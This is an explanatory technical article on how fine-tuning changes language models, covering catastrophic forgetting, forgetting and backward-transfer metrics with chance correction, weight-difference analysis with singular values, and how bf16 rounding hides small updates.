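# Tracking how language models change under fine-tuning: weight drift, forgetting and the parts that stay stable

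## Fine-tuning, drift and forgetting: the background

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model that changes those weights, typically to add a skill, a style or a body of knowledge. It can also do damage, for example when a model that improves at mathematics gets more factual questions wrong or changes which requests it refuses. Engineers won't see this damage in the training loss if they compute that loss only on the new data.

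A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. To find out what an update changed, engineers compare the new checkpoint with an earlier one, called the reference model. Drift is any measured departure from the reference model. Drift in weights is different from drift in answers, so each use of the word should specify which is meant. The weight difference, written ΔW for a single matrix, is the changed model's weights minus the reference model's.

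### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete transformer in about ten lines of code, which the description here follows.

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It looks up each token's row in a matrix of input embeddings, which gives one vector per position in the text. These vectors start the residual stream, which passes through all the layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

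A layer makes two such additions, one from attention and one from the MLP, or feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares each query with the keys at the same and earlier positions, then averages the corresponding values, weighted by how well their keys match. An output matrix maps this average to a vector that the layer can add to the stream. The MLP handles each position separately. One matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function suppresses most of the negative entries, and another matrix shrinks the result back to the stream's width. Before attention and again before the MLP, normalisation rescales the vector at each position to a standard size.

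After the last layer, the model normalises the result once more and multiplies it by the output embeddings, a matrix with one row per token. This gives every token a score, which the model then converts into a probability. Some models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings. In those models, training that changes how the model produces a token also changes how it processes that token as input.

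The matrices are the weights, which stay the same whatever the prompt, while the vectors in the stream are activations that change with each prompt.

### Pretraining and the changes that follow it

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text, and training slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens.

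Continued pretraining trains a model on new data with the same objective. The Olmo team did this in two stages, the first on a mix rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the second with long documents added to help the model handle longer inputs. The model's combined mathematics score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 after the first stage, then fell to 61.4 after the second, so it had lost some mathematical ability before conversational training began.

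Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, which usually come from another source, often a stronger model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. A setting controls how far the model may move from the reference model. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own answers, scores them with a reward, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on outputs sampled from the current model, as RL does here, is called on-policy.

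LoRA can be used for any of these, with far fewer trained parameters. It freezes each original matrix W, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W, so that ΔW = BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the two thin matrices contain about 131,000 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Laubrock (2026) used this rank on every attention and feed-forward matrix of a 7-billion-parameter model in *Represented but misread*.

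Merging averages the weights of two or more checkpoints, number by number, without any further training. The Olmo team ran the mathematics-heavy stage twice with different random seeds and averaged the two resulting models. The two models scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and the merged model scored 69.7, the figure given above.

### One model through three updates

After SFT, the Olmo team trained the same model with DPO and then with 750 steps of RL. After the first public release, they continued that RL run to 2,300 steps. Ettinger and colleagues report scores at each point.

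| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

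DPO improved chat and mathematics but made instruction following worse, with the IFEval score falling by 3.3 points. That drop is unlikely to be noise, because the team found a standard deviation of about 0.9 points when they repeated the test on the same model. The safety average moved by half a point, which is weak reassurance for an auditor who has to judge whether the model is still safe to use. The average can stay the same if new refusals offset new cases of compliance, and detecting this requires comparing the individual answers from both checkpoints.

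The RL stage repaired instruction following but lowered factual recall by 5.1 points, on a test whose scores normally vary by less than 0.2. The engineer wants to know whether the model has lost the facts or still has them but no longer produces them (hidden knowledge), because the remedies differ. The auditor's safety results are for the DPO checkpoint, which nobody now intends to deploy.

Longer RL is the most instructive of the three updates because it only added more passes over the same RL data, yet safety rose by 14.8 points, more than in the two earlier updates combined. The rise is welcome, but an auditor who had approved the update without close review as "the same training, only longer" would have underestimated how much it could change, and would still need to find out which kinds of request accounted for the rise. The chat score rose by 9.5 points and then fell back to exactly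 where it began, so an engineer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would miss both changes.

A loss found after one training stage sometimes comes from an earlier one. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that went through extra training on reasoning, then SFT, then a variant of DPO. Evaluations after the last step showed that it had become worse with long inputs. The team traced the loss to the reasoning stage, two steps earlier, though the preference data probably contributed, as none of it ran past 24,000 tokens. They recovered the base model's long-input score by merging the final model, with a weight of 0.9, and an older checkpoint that still handled long inputs well, with a weight of 0.1. The team needed the old checkpoints for both the diagnosis and the repair.

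### Measuring a change in probabilities

Test scores count right answers and so miss changes that stop short of flipping one. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the probabilities themselves. For a reference distribution P and a new distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

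Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and after fine-tuning the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Putting the fine-tuned model first gives 0.311 nats instead, so researchers should always state which order they used.

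In this example "yes" is still the more likely answer, so a test that records only the top choice would find no change. If the reference model instead gives the two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.45 and 0.55, the top choice changes even though the divergence is only 0.020, less than a tenth of that in the first example.

For real text, the divergence is calculated over the whole vocabulary at each position and usually averaged over positions. Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which is broader than the everyday sense because it includes improvements. The result also depends on which texts are averaged, so a low divergence on encyclopedia articles is no evidence that the model's outputs on medical questions have stayed the same.

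### Catastrophic forgetting

Forgetting in neural networks is a much older problem than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the seventeen single-digit sums that involve a one until it got all of them right, then trained it on the sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget old pairings when they learn new ones, but in the classic experiments they do so gradually. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found the same abrupt loss in networks of other sizes and types, and the problem became known as "catastrophic forgetting".

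French attributes the forgetting to shared weights. The weights that store the old sums must change to store the new ones, and the new training contains no penalty for spoiling the old answers. Sharing weights also lets a network generalise to inputs it has never seen, so designers can't just give every fact its own weights. This forgetting is a severe form of a tension that any learning system faces between stability (keeping what it has learned) and plasticity (learning new things). For example, freezing all of a network's weights would preserve what it has learned but prevent it from learning anything new.

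In 1989 Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg showed that a network which failed every old item could often relearn the whole set very quickly, so it had lost less than its failures suggested. Later studies found cases of deeper loss. In 1993 Hetherington and Ken McRae found that interference disappeared if the network had first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Language models still forget when they are fine-tuned, even though they have first trained on huge samples of text.

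Research since then has mostly been called continual learning, in which one model trains on a series of tasks and has to perform well on all the tasks so far. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as still almost entirely lacking this ability, and *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes sharp losses on earlier tasks as a persistent problem in fine-tuning language models on one task after another. Two kinds of remedy are elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and replay, which mixes old material into the new training. Marek and colleagues reproduced the old result with a transformer of 2 million parameters, which they taught addition, then reversing digits, then sorting them, then modular addition. Under ordinary training, learning each new task destroyed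 the model's ability to do the earlier ones, and replay prevented this loss entirely.

They also dispute that stability and plasticity must conflict. They argue that the conflict appears when the training objective contains nothing to protect old behaviour, or when the model has no spare capacity. To test the second condition, they took two small models, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one had to trade one language against the other. This seems to show convincingly that the conflict isn't inevitable, at least at that scale. But most of their models had fewer than 50 million parameters and learned only one new task, and some models in use have trained on tens of thousands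 of tokens per parameter, so it remains unclear how much spare capacity a given production model has.

### Behaviour, weights and activations

Researchers can look for change in a model's behaviour, weights and activations. Behaviour is what the model outputs, including its answers, its test scores and the probabilities behind them. Researchers can compare weights directly, through ΔW, without running the model. Activations lie between weights and behaviour, and are the vectors the model computes on the way from a prompt to an answer. Someone who can only send prompts to a model sees only its behaviour, while someone who has both checkpoints can examine all three.

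A large change in a model's weights or activations doesn't always mean a large change in its output. A model with two weights shows this. It multiplies its input by a to get an activation, then multiplies the activation by b to get a score. With a = 2, b = 3 and an input of 1, the activation is 2 and the score is 6. If the weights change to a = 6 and b = 1, the weight difference is larger than the original weights and the activation triples, but the score stays the same for every input because the product of a and b is still 6. Similarly, in a real transformer, tripling the matrix that computes the values in an attention layer and dividing that layer's output matrix by three leaves everything downstream unchanged.

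A small change in the weights can also change the model's answer. Suppose the two-weight model answers "yes" whenever its score is above 5.99. Starting again from a = 2 and b = 3, lowering b to 2.99 leaves the activation unchanged but reduces the score from 6 to 5.98, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

Laubrock found something close to this second case in a real model. He asked several models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, and measured how well their answers separated true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 4.54 is the maximum for his set. The pretrained version of Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored −0.88, meaning it leaned towards "true" more strongly for false statements than for true ones. After SFT it scored 4.54. Laubrock also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property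 from a model's activations, to tell the true statements from the false. The probe scored 4.54 on activations from both before and after SFT. The pretrained model's activations therefore already contained the information, but its answers did not reflect it.

The way the model arranged the information in its activations still changed a good deal. A probe trained only on statements without a "not" scored −1.43 on the negated ones before SFT and +3.05 after it. Also, a probe that already scores the maximum can't show an improvement.

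## Measuring what a model has forgotten

An engineer measures forgetting by giving a model the same questions before and after an update and finding the ones it no longer gets right. The result depends on several choices, which the engineer should make before seeing any scores.

### The procedure

To measure forgetting, an engineer first chooses a reference model to compare against. By the end of the longer RL run, Olmo 3's factual recall was 2.2 points below the SFT checkpoint and 6.1 points below the DPO checkpoint. The 6.1-point drop is the effect of RL alone, while the 2.2-point drop combines the effects of DPO and RL. With checkpoints saved during the RL run, the engineer could also separate what the model gained from what it lost and never recovered.

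The next step is to test old abilities, including some that nobody tried to protect. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to classify the stance of a text. Its accuracy on four unrelated tasks fell by an average of 4.34 points. When they mixed replay of one old task into the training, average accuracy on those four tasks still fell by 3.99 points, which a test of the replayed task alone could not have revealed.

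The engineer then keeps everything else that affects an answer the same: the prompt's wording, any worked examples, the sampling settings, the length limit and the rule for extracting the final answer. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) sampled at a temperature of 0.6 (which makes likely tokens even more likely), allowed most models up to 32,768 tokens per answer and repeated every test with at least three random seeds.

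Finally, the engineer runs both models on the same items, saves every answer, and compares the answers item by item. Saving only the average scores would lose the individual answers needed for this comparison.

### Backward transfer between tasks

An older measure works with whole tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing a model on every task each time it finishes learning one. Suppose a model learns to answer questions about medicine, then law, then tax, with these accuracies:

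| | Medicine | Law | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning medicine | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| After learning law | 78% | 85% | 20% |
| After learning tax | 70% | 88% | 80% |

Backward transfer is the final accuracy on each earlier task minus the accuracy just after the model learned it, averaged over all tasks but the last. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after learning task i, and there are T tasks, then

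BWT = [ Σ ( R(T, i) − R(i, i) ) ] / (T − 1), summing over i from 1 to T − 1.

Here medicine lost 20 points and law gained 3, so BWT = (−20 + 3)/2 = −8.5 points. Negative values mean forgetting.

Some papers use the opposite sign. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) reverses the subtraction and divides by the number of tasks including the last, so the same table gives +5.7. *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026) also uses positive values for forgetting, and acknowledges that its project got the sign backwards at one point. A backward transfer figure is therefore close to useless without its formula.

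In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on eight tasks in turn. Plain SFT gave a backward transfer of −13.93. A method that holds the model close to a teacher copy of itself scored far better, at −1.00, but its final score on meeting summaries was only 27.78, against 59.23 for plain SFT. It probably had little to forget on that task because it had never learned to summarise meetings well. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report average final accuracy alongside backward transfer, which helps to reveal cases like this.

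The table also has no row for abilities that a language model picked up in pretraining, because no checkpoint marks when it finished learning a subject such as geography. For those abilities, engineers use the reference model's score as the starting point.

### The rise in loss on old text

Loss can be used to measure forgetting without questions or an answer key. The engineer sets aside some text of the old kind, which neither model trains on, and computes each model's loss on it. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token. Forgetting is the fine-tuned model's loss minus the reference model's. If the loss goes from 2.00 to 2.10 nats per token, the fine-tuned model gives the actual tokens about 10% less probability on average (e^−0.10 ≈ 0.905).

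*Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) measures this rise from the end of training on each task and replaces negative values with zero. Averaging the results over many texts can overstate forgetting, because random falls no longer cancel out random rises. *The Art of Not Forgetting* keeps negative values and measures in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. Before measuring forgetting on its 15 collections of text, which range from Shakespeare to Python documentation, it checks that the model predicts each one better than a simple table of which symbol tends to follow which. This check is worth copying, because a model that can't beat the table has learned too little for a forgetting score to be meaningful.

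Loss is related to the KL divergence, but it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. On text sampled from the reference model, the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference. On human-written text, the loss can fall even though the models differ.

The main weakness of this measure is that it doesn't identify which ability suffered. A model fine-tuned on conversations may have lost no facts and still predict raw web pages less well, simply because it now gives more probability to conversational text.

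### Counting the items that change

Harmon and colleagues argue that knowing one fact, such as the name of a US president, does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore sort every test item by whether the model got it right before and after training. Here, forgetting is the share of all test items that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right.

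Losses and gains on individual items can cancel almost exactly in average accuracy. Cho and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 medical questions and tested it on four other tasks with 512 items each. Average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, although 3.56% of items (about 73 of 2,048) went from right to wrong and 3.61% (about 74) went from wrong to right.

They also report retention, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. Its denominator is different, so it doesn't simply equal 100% minus forgetting. Take a test of 1,000 items with four options each, on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%:

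| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Forgetting is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%, and retention is 640 out of 800, or 80%. Backward transfer is 6%. The ten-point fall in accuracy is forgetting minus backward transfer, and many other pairs of values would have given the same fall.

### Subtracting lucky guesses

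The model may have guessed correctly on some of those 160 items the first time and incorrectly the second, which looks the same as forgetting. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the two accuracies and the number of answer options, k.

They suppose that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, random picks produce three wrong answers for every right one, so the number of lucky answers is a third of the number of wrong ones. In the example, the reference model got 200 items wrong, which implies about 67 lucky answers. They then multiply this by the fine-tuned model's error rate of 30%, which gives 20 items that were right by luck and later wrong. In general,

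F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after),

where a is accuracy as a fraction. For the example this is (0.20/3) × 0.30 = 0.02. Chance-adjusted forgetting is 16% − 2% = 14%.

For backward transfer, the model has to be wrong before and lucky after. The expected share is 0.20 × (0.30/3), which is again 0.02, so adjusted backward transfer is 6% − 2% = 4%. The two corrections are always equal, which means that the net change in accuracy stays at ten points unless one of the adjusted figures would be negative, in which case Harmon and colleagues set it to zero. (Their own illustration has the same fall from 80% to 70%, with 10% of items lost, and gives an adjusted figure of "about 6%". Their formula gives 8%.)

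They also calculate the most a model could forget, since it can't forget what it hadn't learned before fine-tuning. This maximum is (k × a_before − 1)/(k − 1), or 73.3% in the example. The model therefore lost 14 of the 73.3 points it could have lost, about a fifth.

### When the guessing assumptions fail

The correction assumes that guesses are uniform across the options and independent between the two models, and both assumptions can fail. A model that can rule out two of four options guesses right half the time, so it has more lucky answers than the formula allows for. If fine-tuning makes a model favour option A when it guesses, some of the resulting flips look like forgetting. But when sampling has little randomness, both models may make the same guess, and the formula then subtracts flips that never occurred.

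The formula also underestimates how many lucky guesses will later be wrong, because it applies the average error rate to guessed items, which a model is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the reference model in the example takes the same test twice, with fresh guesses each time. It guesses on about 267 items and gets 67 right by luck. On the second attempt, it gets three-quarters of those 67, or 50, wrong. The formula subtracts only 13, so it gives 3.7% forgetting for a model that hasn't changed. Similarly, if the fine-tuned model still has to guess on all 267 items, the better estimates for the example are 11% forgetting and 1% backward transfer, not 14% and 4%.

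How much this matters in practice is less clear, because real models don't guess afresh every time. Harmon and colleagues found 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer in Intellect-2, and they suspect that training had barely changed the model. This suggests that the false reading is fairly low for a strong 32-billion-parameter model. An engineer can measure the false reading directly by running the reference model twice with different seeds and applying the same formula to the pair. A forgetting score below the resulting value means little.

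### Forgetting in widely used models

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, comparing each trained model with the checkpoint it started from. They mainly used 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subdivisions, which they grouped into categories such as logic, science and culture. The final version of the study adds six sets of open-ended mathematics problems. They call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10 to 20%, and high above 20%. The table gives overall results for some of the smaller models, as percentages of items.

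| Training | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 |
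| Reasoning training on little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training on much mixed data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning training on much code data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training on much mathematics data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Continued pretraining on a specialist subject caused low to moderate forgetting and few gains elsewhere. Instruction tuning (fine-tuning a base model to follow requests) and reasoning training that started from a base model caused about as much forgetting, but also large gains in mathematics and logic. Reasoning training that started from an instruction-tuned model changed little outside open-ended mathematics when it used a small amount of data. With a lot of data, the results varied widely and no single factor explained them, though models trained on a narrow subject tended to forget more. The study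 found no systematic difference between SFT and RL, but this is weak evidence that the two are equivalent, since the models also differed in their starting checkpoints and data.

These losses are real but mostly well short of catastrophic, and Harmon and colleagues contrast them with the severe forgetting common in continual-learning experiments.

Losses varied by category. During instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 lost 25.3% of culture items and 20.6% of general knowledge items, but only 5.9% of science and technology items.

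Larger models generally forgot less. For instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. For the code models, forgetting as a share of the most each model could have forgotten fell steadily with size, from 13% for the smallest to 9% for the largest. The raw figures (6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4%, from smallest to largest) don't show this steady decline because the larger models could have forgotten more.

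Merging a trained model with its starting checkpoint did not reliably reduce forgetting. Merges of Qwen2.5-Coder with its base model lost between 9.5% and 15.3% of items relative to the unmerged coder, depending on the method and the mixing weight. A merge involving OpenThinker3 often repeated words or phrases without giving an answer, whereas the earlier OpenThinker improved slightly. Merging failed for the models whose weights had moved furthest from the starting checkpoint. That distance is a plausible explanation for the failures, but it rests on only a few cases. Merging can work, since Hugging Face used it to repair SmolLM3. An engineer who tries it should run the full comparison again on the merged model.

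### How benchmark comparisons go wrong

**Averages.** Gains on some tasks can hide losses on others, just as they can within a single task. Cho and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model at several learning rates. At one of these rates, average accuracy on four old tasks fell by 3.03 points, while accuracy on the worst-affected task fell by 19.63. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found the same problem using *CapTrack*, a set of tests that covers habits of behaviour as well as knowledge. Models whose average had hardly changed were often substantially worse at handling altered inputs or staying consistent over several turns of conversation. A report should therefore give the worst result and the results by category alongside the average.

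**Answer formats.** A model can produce the correct answer and still be marked wrong because of its format. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that wrote code to store the correct answer in a variable and print it, and others that gave a number when the prompt asked for the letter beside it. When they tested specialised base models with a chat-style prompt and no worked examples, forgetting appeared large, but most of it disappeared once the prompt included examples. They also used a second language model to extract the answers instead of a fixed text-matching rule. This reduced the apparent losses of the worst outlier, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, but did not change the overall trends.

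Harmon and colleagues gave worked examples to the base models but not to the instruction-tuned ones, so some comparisons changed the prompt along with the weights. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the base models also had to answer without reasoning first. The difference in prompts may explain part of the gain in mathematics, and Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to better use of existing knowledge. Where both models can handle both prompts, testing each model with each prompt separates the effect of the prompt from that of training.

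Whether a formatting failure counts as forgetting depends on how the model is used. The failure is serious for software that expects a single letter, but trivial for a person reading the reply. In either case, proving that the knowledge is gone requires a recovery test, not just a wrong answer.

**Sampling noise.** AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. Scores on larger tests vary less, and testing both models on the same questions reduces the error further. In the 1,000-item example, the standard error of the ten-point fall is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 if the two models had answered different questions of the same difficulty. When answers are sampled randomly, some also switch between right and wrong without any change to the model. To check their formula, Harmon and colleagues counted only items on which two seeds agreed both before and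 after training. Across the benchmarks, this stricter count correlated strongly with chance-adjusted forgetting. The correlation supports the ranking of losses more than their exact size, since two measures can correlate strongly even when one is consistently higher.

A benchmark category can cover less than its name suggests. The "culture" category, which showed some of the largest losses, contains only two tests, one on sport and one on film recommendations. Those losses are a reason to test cultural knowledge properly, but they don't establish that a model has become worse at, say, religious customs or literature. Thede and colleagues, who tested models of up to 80 billion parameters, found pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviour as well as in factual knowledge, so factual questions alone would have missed much of the change. Harmon and colleagues left safety tests out of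 every comparison that involved a base model, because worked examples in the prompt would have biased the answers. An auditor therefore can't tell from their instruction-tuning figures whether the tuning made those models safer or less safe.

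## Measuring which weights move and which stay fixed

An engineer who has the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set of weights from the other to see where training changed the model, which a forgetting score doesn't show. Summarising billions of small differences is harder. Researchers who summarised them differently have reached opposite conclusions about what appear to be the same checkpoints.

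### Comparing two checkpoints

The engineer first pairs each matrix in the fine-tuned model with the matrix of the same name and shape in the reference model. If fine-tuning added tokens to the vocabulary, the embedding matrices have extra rows with no counterpart, which need separate treatment. After LoRA training, the files may contain only the thin matrices B and A, in which case ΔW is BA times the adapter's scaling factor. The reference has to be the checkpoint that training started from. A base model and the chat model made from it usually have the same matrix names and shapes, so subtracting the wrong one gives plausible numbers and no error message.

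The usual measure of the size of ΔW is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Larger matrices have larger norms even when every entry moves by the same amount. An embedding matrix with 100,000 rows and 2,000 columns has 50 times as many entries as a 2,000 by 2,000 attention matrix, so its norm would be about seven times as large (√50 ≈ 7.1). Dividing by the norm of the reference matrix gives the relative norm, ‖ΔW‖/‖W₀‖, which allows a fairer comparison between matrices of different sizes. The engineer reports it layer by layer, separately for the attention matrices, the MLP matrices and the normalisation weights.

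Two updates with the same norm can affect a matrix quite differently, and singular values help distinguish them. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches inputs in that direction. The leading channels have the largest singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. The table shows the effect of adding 0.3 to one of its entries.

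| Entry raised by 0.3 | Relative norm of ΔW | New singular values | Turn of the leading output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (3 to 3.3) | 9.5% | 3.30 and 1.00 | 0° |
| Bottom left (0 to 0.3) | 9.5% | 3.02 and 0.99 | 6.4° |

Raising the top-left entry strengthens the leading channel, while raising the bottom-left entry mainly turns it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure both effects in *The Path Not Taken*. For strength, they divide the norm of the change in the singular values by the norm of the original singular values, which gives 9.5% for the top-left change and 0.6% for the bottom-left change. For direction, they place the k leading output directions of the original and fine-tuned matrices in the columns of U₀ and U₊, respectively. The singular values of U₀ᵀU₊ are the cosines of the k angles between the two subspaces. They do the same for the input directions.

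These angles can be misleading when neighbouring singular values are almost equal. If the k-th value is 2.00 and the next is 1.99, a tiny update to the matrix can swap their order and make the largest angle jump to 90°. It's safer to choose k where there is a clear gap between the k-th value and the next.

Directions matter most when the two models are closely related. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open models. Singular values were enough to separate unrelated models from models in the same series, but distinguishing between models fine-tuned from the same base also required directions.

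### Distance travelled and distance from the start

When a model goes through several updates, its weights can move a long way and still end up near where they started. Path length is the sum of the step sizes, Σ‖W_t − W_(t−1)‖, while net displacement is the distance from the starting weights to the final ones, ‖W_T − W₀‖, where T is the number of updates. Path length is never less than net displacement. It also tends to increase with more frequent checkpoints, which capture small detours, so path lengths are comparable only between runs with similar checkpoint spacing.

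In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Tibetan text, then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Tibetan instructions and translations. Averaged over 435 components, the norm of the weight difference was 2.29 for the pretraining stage and 0.358 for SFT. These add up to a path of about 2.65, while the net displacement from the original weights to the final ones was 2.33.

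If SFT had continued in the same direction as the pretraining stage, the net displacement would also have been 2.65. Steps at right angles would have given √(2.29² + 0.358²) ≈ 2.32, very close to the reported figure. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over components of very different sizes. Still, it fits poorly with the study's conclusion that SFT consolidated the earlier changes, which is based on a correlation of about 1.0 between the weight changes in the two stages. That correlation appears to be between the sizes of the changes in each component, so an embedding matrix could move a long way in both stages but in unrelated directions. The cosine between the two weight differences would test the conclusion directly.

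In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tracked weights across the saved checkpoints of one RL run. About 72% of the weights never changed, 20% ended with different values, and 8% changed during training but returned to their starting values. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would wrongly count that 8% as never having changed.

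### The bf16 trap

Whether a weight counts as changed depends on how the computer stores it. Developers usually store language models in bf16, a 16-bit format that uses only seven bits for the digits after the leading 1. Neighbouring bf16 numbers differ by between 0.4% and 0.8%, so the gap between them grows with the size of the number.

Suppose training adds 0.001 to a weight of 0.5. The next bf16 number above 0.5 is about 0.5039, and 0.501 is closer to 0.5, so the stored weight doesn't change. Near 0.01 the gap is only 0.00006, and the same update moves the weight by about 16 places. (Subtracting 0.001 from 0.5 would just register, because the gaps below 0.5 are half as wide.)

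What happens to the lost 0.001 depends on the training software. Many programs keep a second copy of the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format. That copy holds 0.501, and another update of the same size takes it to 0.502, which rounds to 0.5039 in bf16. Without the fp32 copy, the weight rounds back to 0.5 after every such step, no matter how many there are. A released bf16 checkpoint looks much the same in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from an unchanged weight whether training had no effect on it or rounding hid the effect.

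Losing updates in this way also changes how the model trains. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of models that control robots, compares losing updates to lowering the learning rate (the setting that scales each step). Lowering the nominal rate reduces the effective rate even further. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training directly in bf16 needs larger learning rates. An engineer who adds an fp32 copy may therefore have to lower the learning rate.

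RL is especially prone to this because its learning rates are low. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. Adam, the usual optimiser, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate per step, whatever the size of the gradient. An update changes the stored value only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight, so one step of 0.000003 changes only weights smaller than about 0.0008, and most weights are larger. Raising the learning rate offers little help, because rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable in their experiments.

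A test for unchanged weights should allow for this spacing. Zhu and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if

|w_new − w_old| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w_new|, |w_old|).

Two different bf16 numbers of ordinary size differ by at least about 0.4% of the larger one, so only identical numbers pass this 0.1% test. This is true only of bf16 values, so an engineer with an fp32 checkpoint should convert it to bf16 first.

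Earlier work used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 instead. For weights smaller than about 0.002, that is wider than the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers, so it misses real changes. In the table, the last-column figures for DeepCoder and DeepScaleR come from Zhu and colleagues, and the fixed-tolerance figures for both models come from *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). For the other models, both figures come from Mukherjee and colleagues, who used a tolerance of 0.00000001 as the stricter test.

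| Model | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder 1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
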